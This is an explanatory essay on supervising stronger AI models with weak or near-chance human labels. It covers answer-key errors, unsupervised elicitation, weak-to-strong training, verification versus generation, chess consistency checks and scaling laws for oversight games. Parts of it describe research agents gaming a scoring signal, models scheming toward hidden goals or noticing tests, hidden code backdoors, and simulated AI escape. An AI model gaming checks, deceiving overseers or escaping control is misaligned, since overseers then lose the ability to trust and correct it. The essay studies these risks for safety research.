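
An answer key with random errors makes every evaluator look closer to chance. Suppose an evaluator is right with probability t on two-option questions, and the key is wrong on a share e of them, independently of the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator gets credit when both are right or both are wrong:

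measured accuracy = t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

measured guess-corrected score = true score × (1 − 2e)

| Share of wrong keys | True score 0.10 | True score 0.50 | True score 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Random errors in an answer key substantially lower an excellent score but barely change one near chance. They cannot explain why the majority of 25 researchers did no better than guessing on pairs of research ideas, since only about 2.5% of the labels there were wrong. But if an AI model is right on 98% of questions with written answers and 5% of the keys are wrong, about 7% of its answers will be marked wrong, though roughly seven in ten of those will be correct.

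Errors in the answer key can inflate measured human accuracy when human evaluators share them, as they may if they learned the same mistaken rule. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. An expert makes the same mistake on those 10 and is right on 80 of the other 90. An AI model is right on 98, including all 10 with a wrong key. Graded against the key, the expert scores 90% and the model 88%, although their true accuracies are 80% and 98%. Measured human accuracy near the frontier can therefore be too high as well as too low, and a comparison with AI can rank the less accurate of the two higher.

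Checking only the answers that disagree with the key restores credit to a model that was right, but it misses cases where the model and the key are wrong in the same way. Some specialists in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes a shared mistake more likely. To find shared mistakes, experts would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers that match the key.

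## Training a strong model on barely informative human labels

In a 2025 experiment, five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picked the one they thought a man had written. They were right 60% of the time on one set of pairs and 53.8% on another. A language model reached 80% accuracy on the same task without using their answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses this task because models are far better at it than people. The five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, labelled 100 pairs for testing and 48 for training. Their guess-corrected score was 0.20 on the test pairs and 0.08 on the training pairs, which counts as near-chance supervision. Their accuracy over all 148 pairs was 58%, and the gap between the two sets could be due to chance.

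The researchers put the 48 training pairs and their human labels into the prompt of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model trained only to predict text. The human labels were 53.8% accurate, so about 22 of the 48 were wrong. The model did worse with these labels than with correct ones, which raised its accuracy to 80.5%.

### Labels that predict each other

The method that reached 80% without human labels is called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. On the blog task, each item is a claim that a man is more likely to have written post A than post B, and its label is "true" or "false". The search has six steps:

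1. Give eight items random labels.
2. Pick another item, or return to one that already has a label. Show the model all the other labelled items and take the label it finds most probable.
3. Fix any contradictions. "A rather than B" and "B rather than A" cannot both be true, so the program tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
4. Score the whole set of labels.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
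6. Repeat until every item has a label, then use the labels as examples in a prompt or as training data.

The score is

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a weight that the researchers initially set to 50. Suppose there are 100 items. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.8 after seeing the other 99, the log-probabilities add up to about −22. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises, each has a probability of about 0.5 and the sum is about −69. The search therefore favours labels that follow a single recognisable concept. Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, but the penalty for contradictions rules it out.

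With these labels the model was right 79.7% of the time, within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. A follow-up paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, casts doubt on how much the search contributed. They ran the original code on the blog task with settings the inventors had confirmed. The accuracy of the labels peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%, no better than the human annotators.

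They also found that the model was right about 75% of the time when it was given only a description of the task and no examples. The original experiment measured about 65%, perhaps partly because its prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number. A much simpler procedure, in which the model labels some items and then uses its most confident answers as examples for the next round, matched the accuracy achieved with correct labels. In an online post also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one of the inventors says that these follow-ups made him more sceptical that the method works because of mutual predictability.

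The main conclusion still holds, because the model did the task far better than people without learning anything from their labels. Near-chance labels may even have been worse than none, since when Shrivastava and colleagues gave the model examples with random labels, its accuracy on the blog task was significantly lower than with no examples. On another task, choosing the more helpful of two responses, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correct labels. The random label contained no information about which responses were better, so the example probably helped by showing the model the format of the task.

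### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method had to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had a model write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The instructions were only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

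People could easily have supplied that information. If they label 50 pairs correctly, a model has a good chance of spotting the word that all the preferred poems share. In the blog task, by contrast, people can describe what they want in a sentence but cannot label examples reliably. Training on human labels makes most sense when people know something about the goal that the model cannot guess from the instructions.

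### Measuring how much of the gap training closes

Performance gap recovered, the usual measure of weak-to-strong training, compares three accuracies:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the student model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. The measure is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

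One of the experiments by Burns and colleagues used image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer network reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so it recovered

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.42

of the gap. A less capable student reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and recovered 0.58. It had the higher recovery but the lower accuracy, since the measure compares each student with its own potential.

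The measure can also count knowledge the student already had as a gain from the labels. In an experiment in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small model with 52.6% accuracy on general-knowledge questions supervised a larger student model. The student's accuracy was 79.4% before training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. By the formula above, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap before any training. *Trust Functions* therefore measures recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead. Training on the small model's labels raised the student's accuracy to 86.0%, which is 0.87 of the possible improvement on this stricter measure.

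The same correction matters for the blog task. The label-free method recovered 0.96 of the gap if the annotators' 60% is used as the supervisor's accuracy. But Shrivastava and colleagues report 75% accuracy with the description alone and 78% with correct labels, so the description alone would already have recovered 0.83 of the gap.

### Small models in place of people

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family as both supervisors and students. Training the largest model took roughly ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. They trained each supervisor on correct labels, then used it to label new examples for the student.

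The experiments used 22 sets of language questions, converted to two-option form, plus chess puzzles and the human comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT.

| Task | Performance gap recovered by plain training |
|---|---|
| Language questions | more than 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps between supervisor and student |
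| ChatGPT comparisons | usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

On the language questions and chess puzzles, recovery rose with the size of the supervisor. With the weakest supervisors, the case most relevant to near-chance human labels, the outcome depended heavily on the task. The low recovery on the ChatGPT comparisons is the most worrying result for human oversight, because developers collect human judgments in this form. In chess, some large students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without any training, even though the supervisors had some skill.

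Burns and colleagues also tried training only on the 5–20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, the level of the blog annotators on the test pairs, but stopped helping at around 70–80%, probably because losing most of the data does more harm than good once the average label is reasonably accurate.

Their most successful change on the language questions was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the supervisor. The training target becomes a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own verdict. For the largest students, the student's verdict eventually gets a weight of 0.75. If the supervisor labels an answer wrong (0) and the student judges it right (1), the target is

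0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

so training strengthens the student's disagreement instead of correcting it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It also means that the student largely supervises itself, which is only safe if the concept it has settled on is the one people want.

### Higher recovery since 2025

Later methods have recovered more of the gap, but they also used correct labels from another source. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had a small model solve difficult mathematics problems and trained larger models on a selection of its answers. They chose these answers with a trust function, a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate the probability that each answer is right. They trained the trust function on easier problems with known answers.

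The supervisor solved only 4.3% of the problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One student trained on its labels still improved from 18.9% to 26.6% on the AIME, close to the 27.4% it reached with correct labels. But the training labels were much more than 4.3% accurate because they came from a different set of problems, and 69% of them were right after filtering. Filtering made little difference for this student, which reached 26.0% without it, but helped a smaller student more (22.0% instead of 19.6%). A developer cannot filter a human evaluator's labels by reading activations and would have to use something like confidence ratings, which identified the reliable answers in some of the earlier human studies but not in others.

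AI agents have since greatly improved results on preference comparisons. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap at best. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

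The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back the share of the gap they had recovered. That score is calculated from the correct labels, so those labels guided the search for a method even though no student trained on them. On the mathematics task, the agents also noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right, which let them score well without using the supervisor. The researchers deliberately chose a supervisor with better-than-random accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents could do with barely informative labels.

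Recovery can still be negative on unfamiliar data, meaning the student performs worse than its supervisor. Jeon and colleagues found this on 11 of the 19 kinds of corrupted images they tested.

### How many weak labels replace one good one

If human errors are random, enough labels can make up for low accuracy. Suppose the labels have to show a model which of two opposite concepts to apply, such as "a man wrote this" or "a woman wrote this". Each of n labels is right with probability p, independently of the others. On average, right labels outnumber wrong ones by n(2p − 1), and random variation in this surplus is about √n. For the surplus to be twice the variation, we need

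n(2p − 1) = 2√n

which gives

n = 4 / (2p − 1)²

With this many labels, most labels support the wrong concept only about 2% of the time. The term 2p − 1 is the guess-corrected score for two options, so halving the score quadruples the number of labels needed.

| Accuracy of each label | Guess-corrected score | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 16 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 400 |
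| 53.8% | 0.076 | about 690 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 10,000 |

Distinguishing two concepts therefore takes a hundred times as many labels at 51% accuracy as at 60%. At the $17.50 a question that Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers, 100 labels at 60% accuracy would cost $1,750, and the 10,000 needed at 51% would cost $175,000. Similar concepts require more labels, because only the items on which they disagree help to distinguish them. Two concepts that agree on half of the items need twice as many labels as two that disagree on all of them.

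This calculation also suggests why the human labels on the blog task helped so little. With 48 labels at 53.8% accuracy, right labels outnumber wrong ones by fewer than four on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. About three in ten such sets would fit "a woman wrote this" better than the intended concept.

In reinforcement learning, the slowdown appears milder when measured in training steps rather than labels. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how the share of wrong answers shrinks during training with a noisy judge. If the judge has the same accuracy p on right and wrong answers, the number of steps needed late in training to reach a given error rate is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1). Training with a 51% accurate judge would therefore take about ten times as many steps as training with a 60% accurate one. The equation describes the average course of training,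 as if each step used enough answers for the noise to cancel out. A weaker judge requires more answers per step for this to happen, so the total number of labels rises faster than the number of steps.

Their analysis also requires that the model already produce right answers some of the time, because training works by making those answers more frequent. If the model never produces one, neither more labels nor a better judge will help, because there is no right answer to reward.

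### Errors that the student can learn

Now suppose the blog annotators all follow a stereotype, such as always attributing the post about technology to the man, and that the stereotype is right 60% of the time. Their labels are as accurate as before, but a capable student can learn the stereotype and predict every label. Ten labels are enough to favour the stereotype strongly, since ten labels with 60% accuracy and random errors would all match it less than 1% of the time. More labels strengthen that evidence, so the student ends up with 60% accuracy and recovers none of the gap.

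Burns and colleagues tested systematic and random errors on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. In another version, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the first supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as that supervisor.

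They also made imitation trivially easy by stating the supervisor's opinion in every question. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence reward. These drops matter because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, but those supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes may be harder to imitate than people's.

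Imitation also tends to increase as training goes on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every label once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and recommends against training the student for too long. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 0.15, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

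Some label errors do little damage because the student model would have made them anyway. Wen and colleagues compared the labels a model produced under their label-free method with equally accurate labels that had random errors. The model did substantially better with its own labels, and they suspect this is because those labels fitted its understanding of the task. A prompt also holds too few examples for random errors to cancel out.

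Training can even make a student more accurate than both its labels and its original version. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that goes from 60% to 75% accuracy after training on labels that are 70% accurate, and attributes such gains to differences between what the student knows and what the model that labeled the data knows. A human evaluator with 55% accuracy could therefore be more useful than one with 60%, if the first knows something the student doesn't and the second makes the same mistakes as the student.

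The human studies show signs of systematic error, such as the shared opinions of researchers predicting experiments, and training on approval can add more, as it did with the computing students. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong answers die out whenever the judge's discrimination is positive, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found this only partly true of faulty software tests. The share of wrong programs that the tests rewarded declined in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. The flat trend continued in a follow-up with twice as much training.

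### Saying which concept to learn

When a model already has the skill a task requires, people mainly have to tell it which skill to use. A short description was nearly enough on the blog task, but such a description can fail when another concept stands out more to the model.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with public statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, models had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

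These methods used either no labels or correct labels from a much easier task. The experiments did not include weak-to-strong training or fine-tuning, which might have done better. Still, the same failure is likely on superhuman tasks if "what people believe" is easier for a model to pick out than "what is true". Human labels would make the failure worse, because they match what people believe better than they match the truth.

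Good human labels can also add knowledge, even to a capable model. Wen and colleagues trained versions of Claude 4 Sonnet to judge responses, some on 5,000 high-quality human comparisons and some on labels generated by the label-free method. On two difficult test sets, most of the judges they trained scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human comparisons was right 66% of the time. Shrivastava and colleagues found that more than ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points on two tasks, while accuracy with their label-free methods rose much less or fell.

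### Checking what the model learned

People also have to supply a set of questions with answers they trust. Without one, a developer cannot tell whether a model has learned the truth or a popular mistake, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a mistake could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot replace these answers, at least for simple linear students. They describe two possible worlds where only the correct answers differ. Each supervisor answers every question the same way in both worlds, and so does each student trained on the supervisors' answers. In the first world, one supervisor has a squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so training did harm. In the second, the same supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student 8.25, so training helped. A developer could not tell which world they were in by collecting more unlabelled questions.

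A few correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how much is already known about their training, not on the complexity of the student.

Each weak label carries little information, so a test set can be much smaller if its answers are trusted. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a student model's accuracy on two-option questions is 80% or 60%. With correct reference answers, about 25 questions are enough to make the 20-point difference twice the standard error. If the reference answers are only 53.8% accurate, with random errors, the measured difference shrinks to 1.5 points and the developer needs about 4,300 questions. It would often make sense to spend a fixed budget on a few answers carefully established by specialists rather than on thousands of quick judgments.

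The choice of questions matters as much as their number. On questions that everyone gets right, a model that gives correct answers can't be distinguished from one that gives the answers people believe. So the test has to include questions that evaluators usually get wrong but whose correct answers are known, perhaps from an experiment or a proof.

Trusted answers are easiest to get for easy questions, but results on those questions may not carry over to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared ten levels of difficulty on six benchmarks and found that training on one level helped less the further the test questions were from that level. Burns and colleagues saw the same in chess, where models trained only on easy puzzles with correct solutions improved on average. On the hardest puzzles, these models did no better than models without that training,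 and sometimes slightly worse.

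## Whether results on measured tasks carry over to superhuman ones

Scoring human judges requires known answers, so nearly every task measured so far is one that some person can do. Developers have the same problem when they test methods for aligning AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can test these methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch.

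Studies can score evaluators only on outputs whose correctness can be established, which probably makes the evidence too optimistic. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, half of them right, and specialists can establish the truth about only 600. Evaluators judge 70% of those 600 correctly and 52% of the other 400. A study would report 70% accuracy, or a score of 0.40 after correcting for guessing. The corrected score on the other 400 is 0.04, but no study could detect this because there is no answer key for them. Experiments with planted errors have a similar bias, since somebody had to think of each error first.

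Some tests, such as GPQA Diamond, are biased in the other direction because their makers selected questions that non-specialists get wrong. Most real requests to an AI system are not selected this way, and many have parts or consequences that a layperson can check. Experimenters also withheld help that a real overseer might have, such as more time or the chance to run an experiment.

There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Better test questions would remove the pessimistic one, but the optimistic one grows as AI systems take on work further beyond what any specialist can do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on completed research that is too recent for a model to have seen. This would provide realistic problems with known answers, but because people solved them, they still would not be superhuman tasks.

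### Whether judging is easier than producing

Direct measurement is impossible, so people argue from general principles. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues that in most areas of life, evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, football fans can tell who is winning, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

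Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. Yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. Leike calls this incredibly high, but committees that reject most papers often agree by chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on

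0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625

or 62.5% of them. Corrected for chance, the actual agreement is (0.77 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.39. If about a quarter of papers deserved acceptance, each committee's discrimination would be at most the square root of this, or 0.62, by the same reasoning as for the research proposals. It would still be a useful signal for about a hundredth of the effort of writing the paper, although these reviewers were specialists judging their peers.

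Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, is more emphatic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks many people get the intuition that checking is easier than solving from NP, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to check by definition. Most computer scientists believe some of these problems are slow to solve, but this shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

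Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends. But mathematicians have proved that no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Leike also acknowledges exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate.

One reply under Wentworth's post is that an overseer does not have to judge every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the overseer can ask for a simpler one. Another reply is that the producer can supply evidence. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but someone who sees only the result may be unable to show that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is easy.

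An evaluator who rejects whatever is unclear can produce a useful training signal even if they understand only a minority of the outputs. Suppose 500 outputs are right and 500 are wrong, and the evaluator can follow the argument for 200 of the right ones. They approve 190 of those 200, reject everything they cannot follow, and mistakenly approve 25 wrong outputs that seemed clear. Their discrimination is 190/500 − 25/500, or 0.33. But they also reject 310 right outputs, which may include the most original work, and training teaches the model to avoid such work.

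Sceptics answer that the producer may be trying to deceive the evaluator, or that training may make its work misleading even without that intent. A program that never stops will then look as though it obviously does. Security is especially hard to check, because the evaluator has to rule out every possible attack. The layperson in Wei's example can see that a website loads photographs correctly, but not that it keeps passwords safe. One sceptic argues that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers are not expected to catch every problem.

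Optimists reply that other AI systems can look for the flaws, leaving people to confirm them. Leike makes this case in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. A commenter under Wentworth's post cites results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can recognise these tricks fairly quickly once someone explains them. But confirming one flaw does not show that no others remain, so an overseer who can only confirm flaws doesn't know when the work is safe to accept.

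The sceptics also argue that the shortage of known counterexamples proves little, because people would rarely notice a flaw that was too hard for them to verify. The optimists suggest looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, someone who claims that a program is vulnerable can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning.

The two sides may also mean different things by "easier". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes verification is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than the slogan. Oversight requires the stronger claim to be true. If a team of specialists would need a thousand years to produce a piece of work and a hundred to check it, checking is ten times easier but still impractical.

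### Mistakes that nothing corrects later

People's early misjudgments often do little harm because they can learn from the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has progressed this way despite poor individual judgment. Feedback works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. A developer who wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing the system, when the damage could be catastrophic.

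Christiano largely agrees with this part of the argument. He expects that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures will not force them to solve it in time. Leike also considers it an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation when there is no feedback from the real world. He suggests that if running a program might let a dangerous AI escape, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

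Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. People, and later the AI systems themselves, would combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk that the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

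AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI running an experiment might name a file scheming_test.py, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but other research may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from huge amounts of data. People would then be unable to identify the errors.

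Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the evidence wrongly. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the next system is safe as if it is scheming, and a reviewer initially considers the two equally likely. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of scheming at about 33%. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent could then underestimate that chance more than three-hundredfold.

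Optimists hope to make such judgments manageable by splitting them into parts. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say it is unknown how often this is true in safety research. Some parts would still require judgment, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Someone would also have to combine the judgments of the parts, and existing methods for doing so do not properly account for pieces of evidence that share weaknesses.

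Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written at Anthropic a few months before Bowkis and colleagues' paper, gives a partial answer. He concedes that developers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce, and he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much of a year's research. But he thinks people only need to build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and that they trust to solve the harder problem. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field. If it had poor judgment about which ideas to pursue, it could try many and repeat the most interesting experiments.

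A reader objects in a comment under the post that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and repeating an experiment does not help if every copy misinterprets the result. Leike's plan also depends on the work staying readable for long enough. In mathematics, AI systems have already produced a proof too long for anyone to read, and people could accept it only because checking a proof by computer does not require understanding it. No comparable checker exists for the claim that an AI system is safe.

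### What chess players can judge

Chess is one of the few subjects where researchers can study how people judge superhuman work. The best chess programs, called engines, play far better than any person. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses an engine's preferred move as the standard for scoring human players. That move may not be the best possible, but on average it is better than what any person could find.

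*Intuition in chess* tested how well 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, could evaluate positions. Stronger players made smaller errors, and skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error, which would be a correlation of about 0.66 if skill were the only factor in that calculation. Everyone was more accurate on simple positions than on complex ones. Even the weakest participants were very good players, so the results do not show how a beginner would do. But judgment of positions still depended heavily on skill near the top of human ability, which makes it less likely that someone could judge well without being able to play well.

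Small differences in quality seem particularly hard to agree on. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests AI-written chess commentary, classifies moves by how much they reduce the player's estimated chance of winning. It leaves out moves that reduce it by 10 to 20 percentage points because human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about them. The annotators often have sound practical reasons. For instance, an engine assumes perfect play afterwards, while a person may prefer a position that is easier to handle. Even so, two strong engines will often choose between moves that differ by much less than 10 points.

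Neither study measures how often people can pick the better of two superhuman moves. In a direct test, players of different strengths would choose between two engine moves, and a stronger engine would provide the correct answers. The test could separately vary the difference in quality between the moves and the gap in skill between the player and the engines. This would show whether accuracy declines gradually as the skill gap widens or drops to chance at some point.

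People can judge whole games much more easily than single moves, because they only need to see who won. An engine with a 100-point advantage in Elo rating, the usual measure of chess skill, wins about 64% of games, ignoring draws. Picking the winner of a single game as the better engine therefore has a guess-corrected score of 0.28. By the formula used earlier for random errors, someone who knew nothing about chess could identify the stronger engine fairly reliably after 4 / 0.28², or about 51, games. They could not tell from the results which moves were mistakes, however, and few important tasks can be repeated 51 times with no harm from losing.

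### Finding errors through inconsistency

People can sometimes expose a superhuman system's mistakes without knowing any right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for cases where a chess engine's evaluations contradicted each other. If the engine gives different values to two positions that are equivalent under the rules of chess, at least one of those values must be wrong.

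They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. An engine's evaluation assumes that both sides play their best moves, so playing the recommended move should hardly change it. But after the move, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 0%, a contradiction that is visible from the two numbers alone. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

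Other checks rotated or mirrored the board in positions without pawns or castling, where the board's orientation makes no difference. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Check | Positions tested | Evaluations differing by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
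| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

The serious failures were rare, but they still occurred in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. Stockfish, a superhuman engine with a different design, also gave contradictory answers.

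This supports the view that people keep some signal on superhuman tasks, because a contradiction proves that something is wrong. Consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, though, since a useless engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks. Fluri and colleagues also emphasise that finding no contradictions does not mean there are no errors. The share of Leela's mistakes that the checks caught is unknown, so the results do not give a discrimination score.

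Training a model to pass a consistency check might also make the check useless as a warning sign without making the model's answers better overall. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events and checked whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of the questions. Telling the model to consider both versions of the question lowered this to 2.9%, but the share of questions on which rewording changed its forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

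Researchers have found simple strategies that defeat superhuman Go programs. This is encouraging for overseers, because it shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes that people can expose. But Leike concludes from the same results that inputs designed to fool an evaluator can be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. If a superhuman player has such blind spots, human evaluators probably have them too, and a capable AI system could find them.

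### How oversight changes as the skill gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as AI systems outgrow their overseers. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

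1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal. It falls to 36% when the overseer is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues model the relationship as a rising line with a flat section at each end. Below a certain level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as the game allows. Further ability then does not help. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent than the other.

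The slope of the line determines how much a gap in general ability matters. If a 400-point general gap becomes a 400-point gap in the game, the overseer wins 9% of the time. If each general point is worth a quarter of a point in the game, the same gap becomes 100 points in the game and the overseer wins 36% of the time. Oversight is therefore more promising on tasks where extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the system trying to escape.

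Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose each side's skill at the oversight game rises point for point with its general ability, and the two sides are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. A single step across a 400-point gap in general ability then succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 0.24 × 0.24, or 6%, of the time. But if the game favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, of the time.

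For each game, the researchers estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
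| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. If the 51.7% came from a single judgment, the score corrected for guessing would be 0.03, well within near-chance supervision. If it came from two equally difficult steps that both had to succeed, each would succeed about 72% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.44 for each step. The overall figure therefore does not show how much information each judgment carried.

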